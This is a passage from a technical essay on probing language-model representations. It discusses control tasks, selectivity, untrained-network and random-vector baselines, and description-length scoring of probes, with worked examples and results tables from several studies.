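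Their other task was to find, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. Its control randomly assigns each word type one of three behaviours: always point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word of the sentence. The simplest probe, a bilinear one, scores each pair of words with a weighted sum of products of their activations. It reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The running text gives 16.7, which the results table lists for the version with dropout.) The probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. With only three behaviours, the control task can be easier than the real one, so selectivities from different tasks are not on a common scale.

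### Why a rank limit resembles a smaller input

Of these results, the rank-10 probe comes closest to an experiment on input dimension, because it first compresses the activations to ten weighted sums. After training fixes these sums, the rest is an ordinary linear probe with an input dimension of 10 and 450 weights.

The training procedure uses the labels to choose the ten sums, and so the ten directions they measure. Specifying a ten-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space takes $10 \times (1{,}024 - 10) = 10{,}140$ numbers, so most of the probe's freedom lies in that choice. Training can also choose different directions for the real task and for the control. A probe on ten neurons picked in advance would have far less freedom and would probably score well below 64.0% on the control.

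The full linear probe's matrix has 45 rows, so its rank is at most 45, and its tag scores depend on at most 45 weighted sums of the 1,024 activations. Restricting the probe to rank 10 therefore cuts the maximum number of sums from 45 to 10, rather than from 1,024 to 10. A linear probe on concatenated layers also uses at most 45 sums, however many neurons it reads, but the extra neurons give it a wider choice of sums.

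The cut from 45 to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control. A likely reason is that real tags resemble one another. Singular and plural nouns, for example, occur in similar places, and a few directions can separate nouns from verbs before others split them further. The random tags in the control task have no such structure.

### Layers of equal width

The control task also shows how much ELMo's two contextual layers, which are equally wide, differ in how easily a probe can memorise from them. Hewitt and Liang ran the same probes on both layers and on an untrained network, which had random weights but took ELMo's trained vectors for single words as input. The control figures for the second layer and the untrained network are the difference between the other two columns.

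| Activations | Linear: real | Control | Selectivity | One hidden layer: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Linear probes are 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2, even though the two probes have the same number of weights. Word identity appears to be easiest to extract from the untrained network, which mixes in context at random, and hardest from layer 2.

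With the one-hidden-layer probe, the untrained network scores 97.1%, slightly above layer 2, so someone looking at accuracy alone might conclude that layer 2 has learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on layer 2 are less able to use word identity, so to do this well they must rely on something that ELMo learned. The direction of this argument seems right, but "must" is too strong. A linear probe on layer 2 can still learn the correct random tag for 65.2% of words, so a good deal of word identity remains available to it.

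The pattern is also not uniform. For grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2, although the paper's summary describes layer 2 as more selective with every probe and on both tasks.

### Random labels per example and per group

Many researchers use a simpler control that shuffles the labels among individual examples. Held-out accuracy is then at chance on average for any input size, so a chance result does not rule out that a larger input gave the probe an unfair advantage on the real task.

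Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, ran a control of this kind on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their probes used a model's activations to classify whether it had received the real image or a black one, with a peak accuracy of at least 99% in all nine models. For the control, they took 1,000 activation vectors per model from runs with real images in three models, randomly labelled half of them 0 and half 1, and trained the same probe on every layer. Average accuracy was between 47.8% and 48.6%, and no layer of any model exceeded 53%.

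Hong and Quan used the control to rule out that a probe could separate any two sets of activations, and it does rule this out for new examples. But it would have given the same result with a far larger probe. They guard against a large input separately, by compressing every layer to 128 numbers before fitting the probe. With 800 training examples in each round of cross-validation, a linear probe on 128 inputs can't fit most random labellings of even its training set.

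*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compares models of different widths. Its probes predicted whether two countries share a border from the vectors of their names. The vectors had 300 numbers per name in the smallest case and 1,024 in the largest. Accuracy with permuted labels barely changed with vector size, staying between 49% and 52%. The paper calls the difference between real and permuted accuracy "selectivity", which here is roughly real accuracy minus one half.

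The same applies to *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models that assigns each multiple-choice question a random answer letter and trains a probe to predict it. The paper attributes any above-chance control accuracy to the probe's capacity. But each question seems to supply only one example, and if so, a probe of any capacity could exceed chance on held-out data only by luck.

Shuffling labels per example is still useful for finding mistakes. If copies of one example end up in both the training and the test set with the same random label, held-out accuracy rises above chance, which reveals the leak. Training accuracy on shuffled labels also depends on input dimensionality, because it reflects how many labellings the probe can fit. Experimenters who shuffle labels could report training accuracy alongside held-out accuracy without training another probe.

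#### Groups that recur in the test set

A random label can carry over to new examples only if it is tied to something that recurs in them. In tagging, this is the word type. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) instead assigned random labels by position in the text. They had two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reason step by step about a question. They then copied the activation vector at each step of the text into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the vector "recovering" if the second run produced the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes had to predict this label for questions outside their training set.

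Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often. A probe could therefore do well by inferring a vector's position and predicting the usual success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this with two controls. The first gives all vectors at the same position one fixed random label, which a probe can carry over to new questions because the same positions occur in every question. The second shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but makes it random which questions recover. The scores below, averaged over 25 tasks, are the probability that the probe ranks a random "recovering" vector above a random "failed" one, so 0.5 is chance.

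| Labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The probes could learn arbitrary labels for positions to some extent, which per-example shuffling would not have revealed. But position helped little with the real labels, as the last row shows. Assigning a random label to each group measures how well a probe can exploit the group when the labels depend on nothing else, whereas shuffling labels within each group measures how much knowing the group helps on the real task.

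A tagging study can use both controls. Shuffling the real tags among the occurrences of each word would preserve how often "book", for example, is a noun or a verb, but remove the influence of context. A probe's accuracy on the shuffled tags would estimate how well it can predict the real tags from word identity alone. That is arguably closer to what most people want to know than its accuracy on random tags.

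#### Splits without shared words

Experimenters can also keep a probe from benefiting from memorised words by using different words in the training and test sets. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trains probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and no word or token type from the training set appears in the test set. The paper argues that control tasks don't apply to this design, because a probe that had memorised its training words would perform at chance on new ones.

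This is correct for whole words, but a larger probe might still exploit similarities between different words, such as "letter" and "letters", which have nearly the same letter counts and presumably similar activations. Splitting by word type removes one way for extra capacity to improve accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much capacity the probe has.

Mixing the designs in one paper can cause confusion. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports selectivity both for word-labelling tasks and for tasks in which a probe predicts a statistic of a short word sequence. In the labelling tasks, the training and test sets share word types, so a probe can score highly on the control by memorising. In the sequence tasks, the two sets share no sequences, and the paper notes that memorising can't help the control probe. High selectivity is therefore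 much easier to get on the sequence tasks, and is weak evidence about the probe's capacity.

Belinkov points out that it is often unclear how to define the groups for properties of whole sentences. Sentences rarely recur, so an experimenter could instead assign random labels by topic, author or source document, but has to guess which of these a probe might exploit. If the groups were badly chosen, the control would give unwarranted reassurance.

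### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise the design of control tasks on several grounds. One is that it removes the ambiguity of words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. They argue that this leaves a fairly trivial task that does not look like natural language. They also point out that the best solver is a lookup table, which needs no trained weights. It returns the label a word had in the training set and guesses the most common label for any word it does not find.

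Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that a probe can solve only by memorising, so the comparison with a lookup table is accurate. But a lookup table receives the word itself, while a probe receives a vector and has to recover the word from it. A control score therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify the word and how many separate labels it can store, and input size can affect both.

Pimentel and colleagues raise the more serious objection. They ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since people learn words by memorising them and this is part of linguistic competence. Choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise poorly.

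The reply is that the probe itself learns from the annotated corpus that "table" is usually a noun, which shows only that the network can distinguish "table" from other words. If the network had stored that "table" is a noun, in a form common to nouns, a probe could use that form to classify nouns that were not in its training data. Testing on unseen words would therefore distinguish the two cases. However, the objection does count against using selectivity as the only criterion for choosing a probe. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that one might prefer a multilayer probe for grammatical dependencies, where it is more accurate but less selective.

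The two papers also disagree about one kind of error. The one-hidden-layer probe often mistook names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plural proper nouns, and the linear probe did so much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the more flexible probe combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name, and so reflected ELMo less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes are more accurate overall, so misreadings should be more common with the selective ones. The probes' accuracies, 97.3% and 97.2%, are too close to give either argument much support.

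#### Learning the task or reading the representation

Pimentel and colleagues reject the underlying distinction as well. In their view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property, so researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by splitting the probe's expected loss into parts:

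$$H(p, q_\theta) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_\theta).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, $I(T;R)$ is the mutual information between labels and activations, and the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The loss can be low because the activations contain a lot of information about the label or because the probe's probabilities are close to the true ones.

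For a single probe, this matters less than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest, because the last term is never negative, so a low expected loss on new examples guarantees that the activations contain the information. But the confound of input size appears when an experimenter moves from one layer to several, because the change in loss is the sum of a change in information and a change in how well the probe fits, and the loss alone doesn't separate them.

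The paper also argues that selectivity is nearly equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' rival measure, which randomises the representation instead of the labels. The evidence for this is weak. Over more than 10,000 probe settings in each of three languages, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of the same measure, but those correlations are weak too. Their derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. This holds when labels are shuffled per example, but not when each word type has a fixed label and the activations contain information about the word, as they usually do.

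#### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested a similar assumption in *Probing via Prompting*. They reasoned that if only the probe can learn a control task, its accuracy on that task should be the same on any representation. They trained probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. They also tried a method without a separate probe, training a sequence of extra input vectors so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

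| Method | GPT-2: real | Control | Selectivity | Reset GPT-2: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Trained prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

Control accuracy fell sharply on the reset network for all three methods, so it depends on the representation too. The most striking case is the prompt, which had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained network but learned almost nothing from the reset one. Its 13.1% accuracy on real tags there barely exceeds the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. A method that memorises well with a trained network can evidently do so poorly without one.

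The linear probe's control accuracy also varied in the earlier ELMo results, from 65.2% to 75.7% across three sets of activations. But there the effect was reversed, and the untrained network was the easiest to memorise from. A plausible explanation is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the network on top, whereas Li and colleagues reset the parameters of the whole model. So one can't assume that training makes words either easier or harder to identify.

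Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation. This makes it less reliable as a measure of probe capacity alone, but useful for comparing input sizes, where the experimenter needs to know how much a given probe can memorise from a given input.

### Using selectivity to compare input sizes

If a probe gets 97% on real tags but has a low control accuracy, meaning it could barely learn random tags for the same words, then brute memorising is an unlikely explanation for its success. Real tags may still be easier to memorise than random ones, because similar words tend to share them. A high control accuracy shows only that the probe could have memorised its way to a good score, not that it did. The linear probe's 71.2% on the control does not mean that 71.2 of its 97.2 points on real tags came from memorising.

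Li and Subramani subtract the selectivity of a linear probe from that of a multilayer probe and take a negative difference as a sign that the extra capacity captures spurious correlations. On ELMo's first layer the difference is $4.5 - 26.0 = -21.5$. But the multilayer probe's real accuracy was 0.1 points higher, so all of the negative difference comes from its higher accuracy on random labels.

#### Rerunning the control at every size

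Because control accuracy depends on the input, a control run on one layer can't replace a control run on a single neuron or on several concatenated layers. An artificial example has 1,000 equally common words, two possible labels, and activations that are the same at every occurrence of a word. A linear probe on one neuron can only set a threshold on the neuron's value, and the best threshold scores just a few points above 50% on random labels. A linear probe on 768 neurons can fit nearly any random labeling of the 1,000 words if their activation vectors are in general position, so its control accuracy is 100%.

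Suppose the neuron reaches 80% accuracy on the real labels and the layer reaches 97%. When each is compared with its own control, the neuron has a selectivity of nearly 30 points and the layer has $-3$. If the experimenter had reused the neuron's control for both, the layer would have appeared to have a selectivity of about 45 points.

The example also shows why selectivity is not a corrected accuracy. The neuron's selectivity is far higher, but this does not mean that the neuron represents the property better than the layer that contains it. Larger inputs tend to raise control accuracy even when they also supply real information, so ranking by selectivity favours small inputs, the opposite of the bias in ranking by accuracy. Given the layer's control accuracy, its 17-point lead is not yet evidence of anything beyond memorising. Testing on unseen words, or restricting the probe until its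 control accuracy is about as low as the neuron's, could settle whether part of the lead remains.

Each size also needs its own choice of penalty, and the real and control probes at that size should share it. Otherwise, a difference in selectivity might reflect how strongly each probe was penalized. Mehrafarin and Konstas reuse for each control probe the penalty they selected for the matching real one.

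#### Subtraction near the ceiling

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a probe with 92.8% accuracy on the control task can have a selectivity of at most 7.2, however well the network represents parts of speech. At 71.2%, the maximum is 28.8. When real accuracies are all close to the ceiling, as on ELMo, selectivity mostly reflects how low the control accuracy is. Layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher because its control accuracy is 6.0 points lower, even though its real accuracy is also 0.6 points lower.

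A point also means something different near the top of the scale. Going from 96.6% to 97.2% removes about a sixth of all errors, and going from 65.2% to 71.2% also removes about a sixth. Subtraction counts the second step as ten times as large. For their regression tasks, Liétard and colleagues use a ratio instead:

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

For the linear probes on ELMo, this ratio is 0.90 for both layers and 0.85 for the untrained network, so layer 2 no longer has an advantage. With the one-hidden-layer probe it still does, at 0.75 against 0.63 for layer 1 and 0.36 for the untrained network. The ratio becomes unstable when the control error is small, which happens when a probe memorises the control task almost perfectly.

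Whether layer 2 looks better than layer 1 thus depends partly on how one combines the two accuracies, and no formula is obviously right. Publishing both accuracies at every input size lets readers check whether a conclusion holds under other formulas. Measuring loss or codelength instead of accuracy can also help, because two probes that tag the same 97% of words correctly may still give different probabilities to the correct tags.

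## Baselines from untrained networks and random vectors

A control task replaces the labels, but researchers can also keep the real labels and replace the trained network's activations with random vectors or the activations of an untrained network. If a probe still scores higher on a larger input than on a smaller one, at least part of the larger input's lead on the trained network may not come from what the network learned.

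### What each random input keeps

The closest baseline to a trained network is an untrained one with the same architecture. For BERT-base, the experimenter sets all the weights at random, runs the same sentences through the network and trains the same probes. The input dimension matches exactly, whether the probe's input is one neuron, one layer or all 13 layers concatenated. The untrained network also preserves word identity, because each word still has its own input vector, and its random layers mix in information from the surrounding words. When probing single neurons, the experimenter has to select them the same way in both networks, comparing the best of 768 trained neurons with the best of 768 untrained ones rather than with an arbitrary one.

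A simpler baseline replaces the network with a fixed random vector for each word type, so a probe can recognise the word but not its context. The vectors can have any length, so training probes on the real labels with 768 and then 9,984 dimensions shows how much the extra dimensions help when only word identity is available.

The experimenter can also draw a new random vector for each example. Two occurrences of "book" then get unrelated vectors, so the input carries no information about the label. Held-out accuracy is at chance for any input dimension, just as it is when labels are shuffled per example.

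Untrained networks can be made in several ways. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many rarely active features, on several versions of the Pythia language models. One version had the weights from which training had started. For others, they redrew each weight matrix at random with the mean and variance of the trained one, and some of these versions kept the trained word embeddings. On their metrics, the redrawn networks resembled the trained network more than the network with the starting weights did. They suspect this is because the weights differ greatly in size between the start and end of training.

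Whether a baseline keeps the trained embeddings matters a lot for probing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and they still explained about 38% after passing through randomised layers. A baseline with random embeddings would presumably have scored much lower, so comparing against it would have attributed geographic information to the later layers that was already in the embeddings.

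### Two early studies

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before transformers, which read a sentence word by word and update a vector at each step. Their untrained encoder had two layers of 1,000 neurons above random 500-dimensional word vectors, which amount to the fixed-vector baseline. The language model's first layer also had 1,000 neurons. Zhang and Bowman trained multilayer probes to tag parts of speech using all the tagged training sentences, 10% of them, or 1% (about 400 sentences). The lookup table below gives each word its most common tag in the training data.

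| Training data for the probe | Lookup table | Random word vectors | Untrained LSTM, layer 1 | Trained language model, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 90.2 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the untrained layer came within 3 points of the trained one. With 1% of the data, it was 20 points behind and did worse than the lookup table. A probe on the 1,000 untrained neurons scored 3.5 points higher than one on the 500 random numbers with all the data, but 4.6 points lower with the least. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the wider vector also contains information about neighbouring words, but a probe needs enough examples to benefit from either the extra size or that information.

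Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough data, their probes learned to identify the neighbouring words and memorised which combinations went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word, out of about 1,000, from a single activation vector. The probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore can't come from retaining more information about neighbouring words.

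This finding also complicates the baseline, because a probe can memorise more from an untrained network than from the trained one if the untrained network makes words easier to identify. Subtracting the probe's score on the untrained network then overcorrects. Probes memorised much less from Li and colleagues' reset GPT-2, so subtracting their scores on it would undercorrect.

The untrained encoder also helps compare layers of equal width. In one of Zhang and Bowman's translation models, the first layer reached 95.8% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and the second 92.9%. The same layers reached 93.7% and 90.5% without training. Training added 2.1 points in the first layer and 2.4 in the second, so the first layer's lead seems to come from the architecture.

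#### Random sentence encoders

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) varied the dimension of sentence vectors built from trained 300-number word vectors using only random weights. The simplest random encoder multiplies each word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then pools these across the sentence. If it pools by averaging, each of the 4,096 numbers is a weighted sum of the same 300 averages, so a linear probe can't fit anything it couldn't already fit from those averages. Wieting and Kiela allowed taking the maximum across words and setting negative numbers to zero, either of which removes this restriction.

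The table gives accuracy on three probing tasks. SkipThought and InferSent are trained sentence encoders, with 4,800 and 4,096 numbers.

| Task | Pooled word vectors (300) | Random projection (4,096) | SkipThought | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 87.5 | 97.1 | 79.9 | 93.5 |
| Top-level structure of the sentence | 62.7 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| Whether two adjacent words have been swapped | 50.0 | 49.8 | 69.4 | 57.3 |

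InferSent scores 6 points higher than the 300-dimensional baseline on word detection, but 3.6 points lower than a random encoder of the same width. Comparing it only with the 300-dimensional baseline would therefore suggest that its training had improved word detection. The random projection does not help with word order, because pooling discards the order before the probe receives its input.

Wieting and Kiela then tried seven sizes, from 512 to 24,576 dimensions. Accuracy mostly rose with size, though on a few tasks they saw what looked like overfitting at the largest sizes. In classifying questions by type, a random recurrent encoder went from 87.9% at 4,096 dimensions to 92.2% at 24,576, overtaking the 90.8% that InferSent scored at its own size.

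They recommended a random baseline of the same dimension as the encoder under test. However, enlarging the smaller representation to equalise sizes can itself change performance. When they randomly projected InferSent to 24,576 dimensions, its correlation with annotated scores of sentence relatedness fell from 0.885 to 0.795.

### Newer results on transformers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the untrained baseline into a significance test. The experimenter trains the same probe on $B$ randomly reinitialised copies of the network and computes

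$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. In BERT-base, probes for parts of speech beat probes on the random copies only in the middle layers. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies.

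Overfitting may have hidden a real difference on sentiment. Each probe had 768 inputs and about 900 training examples, few enough that a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of them. A layer that fails to beat the baseline may still contain the information. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can partly read from the word embeddings even after they pass through random layers.

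In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) probed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. Each of many linear probes had to distinguish one Python construct, such as the `for` loop, from the same word used elsewhere, for example in a comment. In the untrained network, median accuracy was 0.653 on the residual stream, the vector of 2,240 numbers that passes from layer to layer, and 0.802 on the 6,144 hidden units inside a layer. After 4.2 billion tokens of training, about 0.2% of the total, the median on the residual stream was 0.998.

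The difference between 0.653 and 0.802 may not be due to width, because the first figure covers 164 constructs and the second only 31. The hidden units are also nonlinear functions of the residual stream, so a linear probe on them can use combinations that a linear probe on the residual stream couldn't compute. Running both probes on the same 31 constructs would remove the difference in constructs. Separating width from nonlinearity would also require probes on random subsets of 2,240 hidden units.

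Untrained networks can score above chance even without a trained probe. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's raw neurons. On its detection score, where chance is 0.5, untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68, while the trained models scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection.

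Abdelwahab and colleagues checked their probes for concepts such as ambition using activations closer to fresh noise. They fed random tokens to each language model, trained probes on the resulting activations with the original labels, and tested them on activations from real text. Accuracy fell to around 50% in every layer of all seven models. They believe that this drop and a similar one with random labels demonstrate that the probes do not learn the concepts themselves. But the random activations had no connection to the labels, so probes of any size would have scored at chance.

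An untrained network would have been a harder test. In Llama-3-8B, averaging the vectors from the embedding layer was enough to detect ambition with 87% accuracy, before any layer had processed the context, so a baseline that kept those embeddings and randomised the rest of the network might also do well.

### Comparing the gain at each size

To compare one layer with all layers joined, the experimenter trains four probes, one for each input size in each network. The gain $G$ at a given size is the trained network's accuracy minus the untrained network's. The change in gain is then

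$$G_{\text{all}} - G_{\text{layer}} = \left(A^{\text{trained}}_{\text{all}} - A^{\text{trained}}_{\text{layer}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{untrained}}_{\text{all}} - A^{\text{untrained}}_{\text{layer}}\right),$$

where $A$ is held-out accuracy. The right-hand side is the benefit of joining layers in the trained network minus the benefit in a network that has learned nothing.

Suppose the trained network scores 94% with one layer and 96% with all layers, and the untrained network scores 85% and 90%. Joining layers raises the untrained network's score by 5 points and the trained network's by only 2, so the trained network's advantage falls from 9 points to 6. The 2-point increase is therefore not evidence that the trained network's layers hold different learned information. The smaller advantage is not evidence against this either, because an untrained score of 90% limits the advantage to 10 points,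 and training removed 60% of the untrained network's errors both with one layer and with all layers.

The same thing happens in real data. With all the training data, the first layer of Zhang and Bowman's language model beat that of the untrained network by 3.0 points on parts of speech and by 7.6 points on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories. These gains are 48% and 52% of the untrained network's errors. In Wilam's study, the untrained hidden units already score 0.802, so the largest possible gain is 0.198, compared with 0.347 on the residual stream.

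A harder task or fewer training examples can move scores away from the ceiling. With 1% of the data, the gain on parts of speech rose from 3.0 to 20.3 points. But having fewer examples hurts probes with larger inputs more, so the comparison is worth repeating with several amounts of data. A continuous score also helps. Wilam found that the probe's margin, the distance of test examples from its decision boundary, kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off. The margin is hard to compare across input sizes because it depends on the scale of the probe's weights and inputs, whereas codelength, the subject of the next section, is measured in bits at every size.

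### Same width, different effective dimension

An untrained network has as many neurons as the trained one, but its activations may vary differently. In the earlier example of an L2 penalty, a linear regression probe on 768 neurons had only about 57 degrees of freedom, because most directions varied very little. If an untrained layer has the same total variation spread evenly over all 768 directions, a probe with the same penalty has about 666 degrees of freedom, almost 12 times as many. The baseline could then be too high if the extra freedom lets the probe memorise more words, or too low if the probe fits noise instead.

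Training changes these quantities while the width stays fixed. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracks effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variation. When a model pretrained on language was trained further on time series, the effective rank of its activations on text fell from about 165 to 25. On time series, the middle layers gained effective rank while early and late layers lost it. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) measures how unevenly dimensionality is distributed across layers. During the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, this unevenness fell by 53% from its peak. Later instruction tuning or extra training on code or mathematics changed it by at most 10% in several models. An untrained baseline is therefore likely to match a pretrained model less closely than an earlier or later version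 of that model would.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that activations in six models lie near curved surfaces of at most about 19 to 22 dimensions, although the layers are 768 to 2,048 neurons wide. A linear probe can still use more dimensions than that, because points on a curve can be in general position in a space of any dimension. When they are, Cover's count applies with the layer's full width. For a penalised probe, the spread of variation across directions matters more.

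One remedy is to make the random baseline resemble the trained network in one more respect. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for image networks. They measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output, first with the trained weights and then with random ones. Next, they copied either the singular vectors (the directions a weight matrix stretches) or the singular values (how much it stretches each one) from the trained weights to the random ones. Another control matched how often each output was active.

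Copying the directions improved reconstruction in 11 of 13 models, while copying the stretching factors or the activity levels made it worse in all 13. In ResNet50, the share of variance recovered differed by only 0.003 on average between trained and random weights. Copying the directions alone raised that share by 0.035, while copying the stretching factors lowered it by 0.021 and copying the activity levels lowered it by 0.022. A gain near zero can therefore result from several effects of training that cancel out.

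Spiridonov and colleagues also found large differences between layers of identical shape. Four ResNet50 layers each take patches of 1,152 numbers as input and output 128, yet the decoder recovered 85% of the variance in one layer and between 38% and 52% in the others. About 450 directions accounted for 98% of the input's variation in the first layer, compared with 870 to 970 in the other three. For language probes, an experimenter could draw each word's random vector from a distribution with the trained layer's covariance. A penalised probe would then have roughly the same effective dimension on the random vectors as on the trained layer's activations.

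## Description length: charging the probe for its size

Held-out accuracy doesn't reflect how many weights a probe needed or how many examples it took to learn them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes scoring probes by codelength, which reflects both. Codelength is the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the receiver also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to convey it.

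### Sending labels with a probe

Suppose a sender has the activations and tags of all 950,028 words in the Penn Treebank training set, and a receiver has only the activations. Without a probe, the sender can treat all $K$ tags as equally likely, which costs

$$L_{\text{unif}} = n \log_2 K$$

bits for $n$ words. With 45 tags, this uniform code takes 5.49 bits per word, or about 5,200 kbits (thousands of bits) in total.

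If both people had the same trained probe, they could agree on short codes for the tags it considers likely. A tag to which the probe gives probability $p$ then costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Added up over all words, this is the cross-entropy loss that most probes minimise in training. But the receiver has no labels and so can't train the probe. In the two-part code, the sender transmits the weights $\theta$ first and then the labels:

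$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L_{\text{param}}(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the activation vector of word $i$ and $y_i$ is its tag.

The result depends heavily on how the weights are encoded. At the usual 32 bits per weight, encoding a linear probe on one BERT-base layer takes 1,106 kbits, and encoding one on all 13 layers takes 14,377 kbits, nearly three times the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier (2018) found the same problem with image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the chosen precision itself changes the balance between the description lengths of the model and the data.

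Once the description length includes the probe's weights, memorising shuffled labels doesn't shorten it. A concatenated probe can fit 1,000 random two-way labels perfectly, but no code can send them in fewer than 1,000 bits on average, because the activations contain no information about them. The sender has to use any bits saved on the labels to describe the weights. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random labels for images of handwritten digits, with a loss that included the number of bits needed to encode its weights, the codelength settled at that of the uniform code and the weights held no information.

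### A rough price for each input size

The data do not determine a weight to 32 bits. The uncertainty in a fitted weight shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so any digits beyond that precision are noise. Specifying a weight to a precision of $1/\sqrt{n}$ takes about

$$\log_2 \sqrt{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits, plus a constant that this rough calculation ignores. For 950,028 words, this is 9.93 bits per weight.

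| What the linear probe reads | Weights | Cost of the weights | Share of the uniform code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 45 | 0.45 kbits | 0.01% |
| One layer (768) | 34,560 | 343 kbits | 7% |
| All 13 layers (9,984) | 449,280 | 4,460 kbits | 86% |

If the experimenter picks the best of the 9,984 neurons after looking at the labels, the sender also has to identify it. That takes $\log_2 9{,}984$, or about 13 bits, far fewer than the 450 bits for the weights.

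Under this encoding, concatenating the layers could hardly ever reduce the total description length. The extra weights add 4.3 bits per word, and a good single-layer probe already needs far fewer bits than that to encode each tag. If concatenation saved 0.05 bits per word on the tags, the dataset would need about 110 million words for the saving to offset the extra weights.

This is too harsh, because the rule counts every weight as if the data had to determine it separately. An exact copy of a neuron adds nothing to what a linear probe can fit. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the length of its shortest description, so the copy should add almost nothing to it. Under the half-log rule, the copy adds as much as any other neuron. The same is true of an input that the probe doesn't need. The rule also assumes many more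 examples than weights, but the concatenated probe has only about two words per weight.

### The variational code

The variational code lets the precision differ from weight to weight. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that matter and wide for weights that could take many values without hurting the predictions. The codelength is

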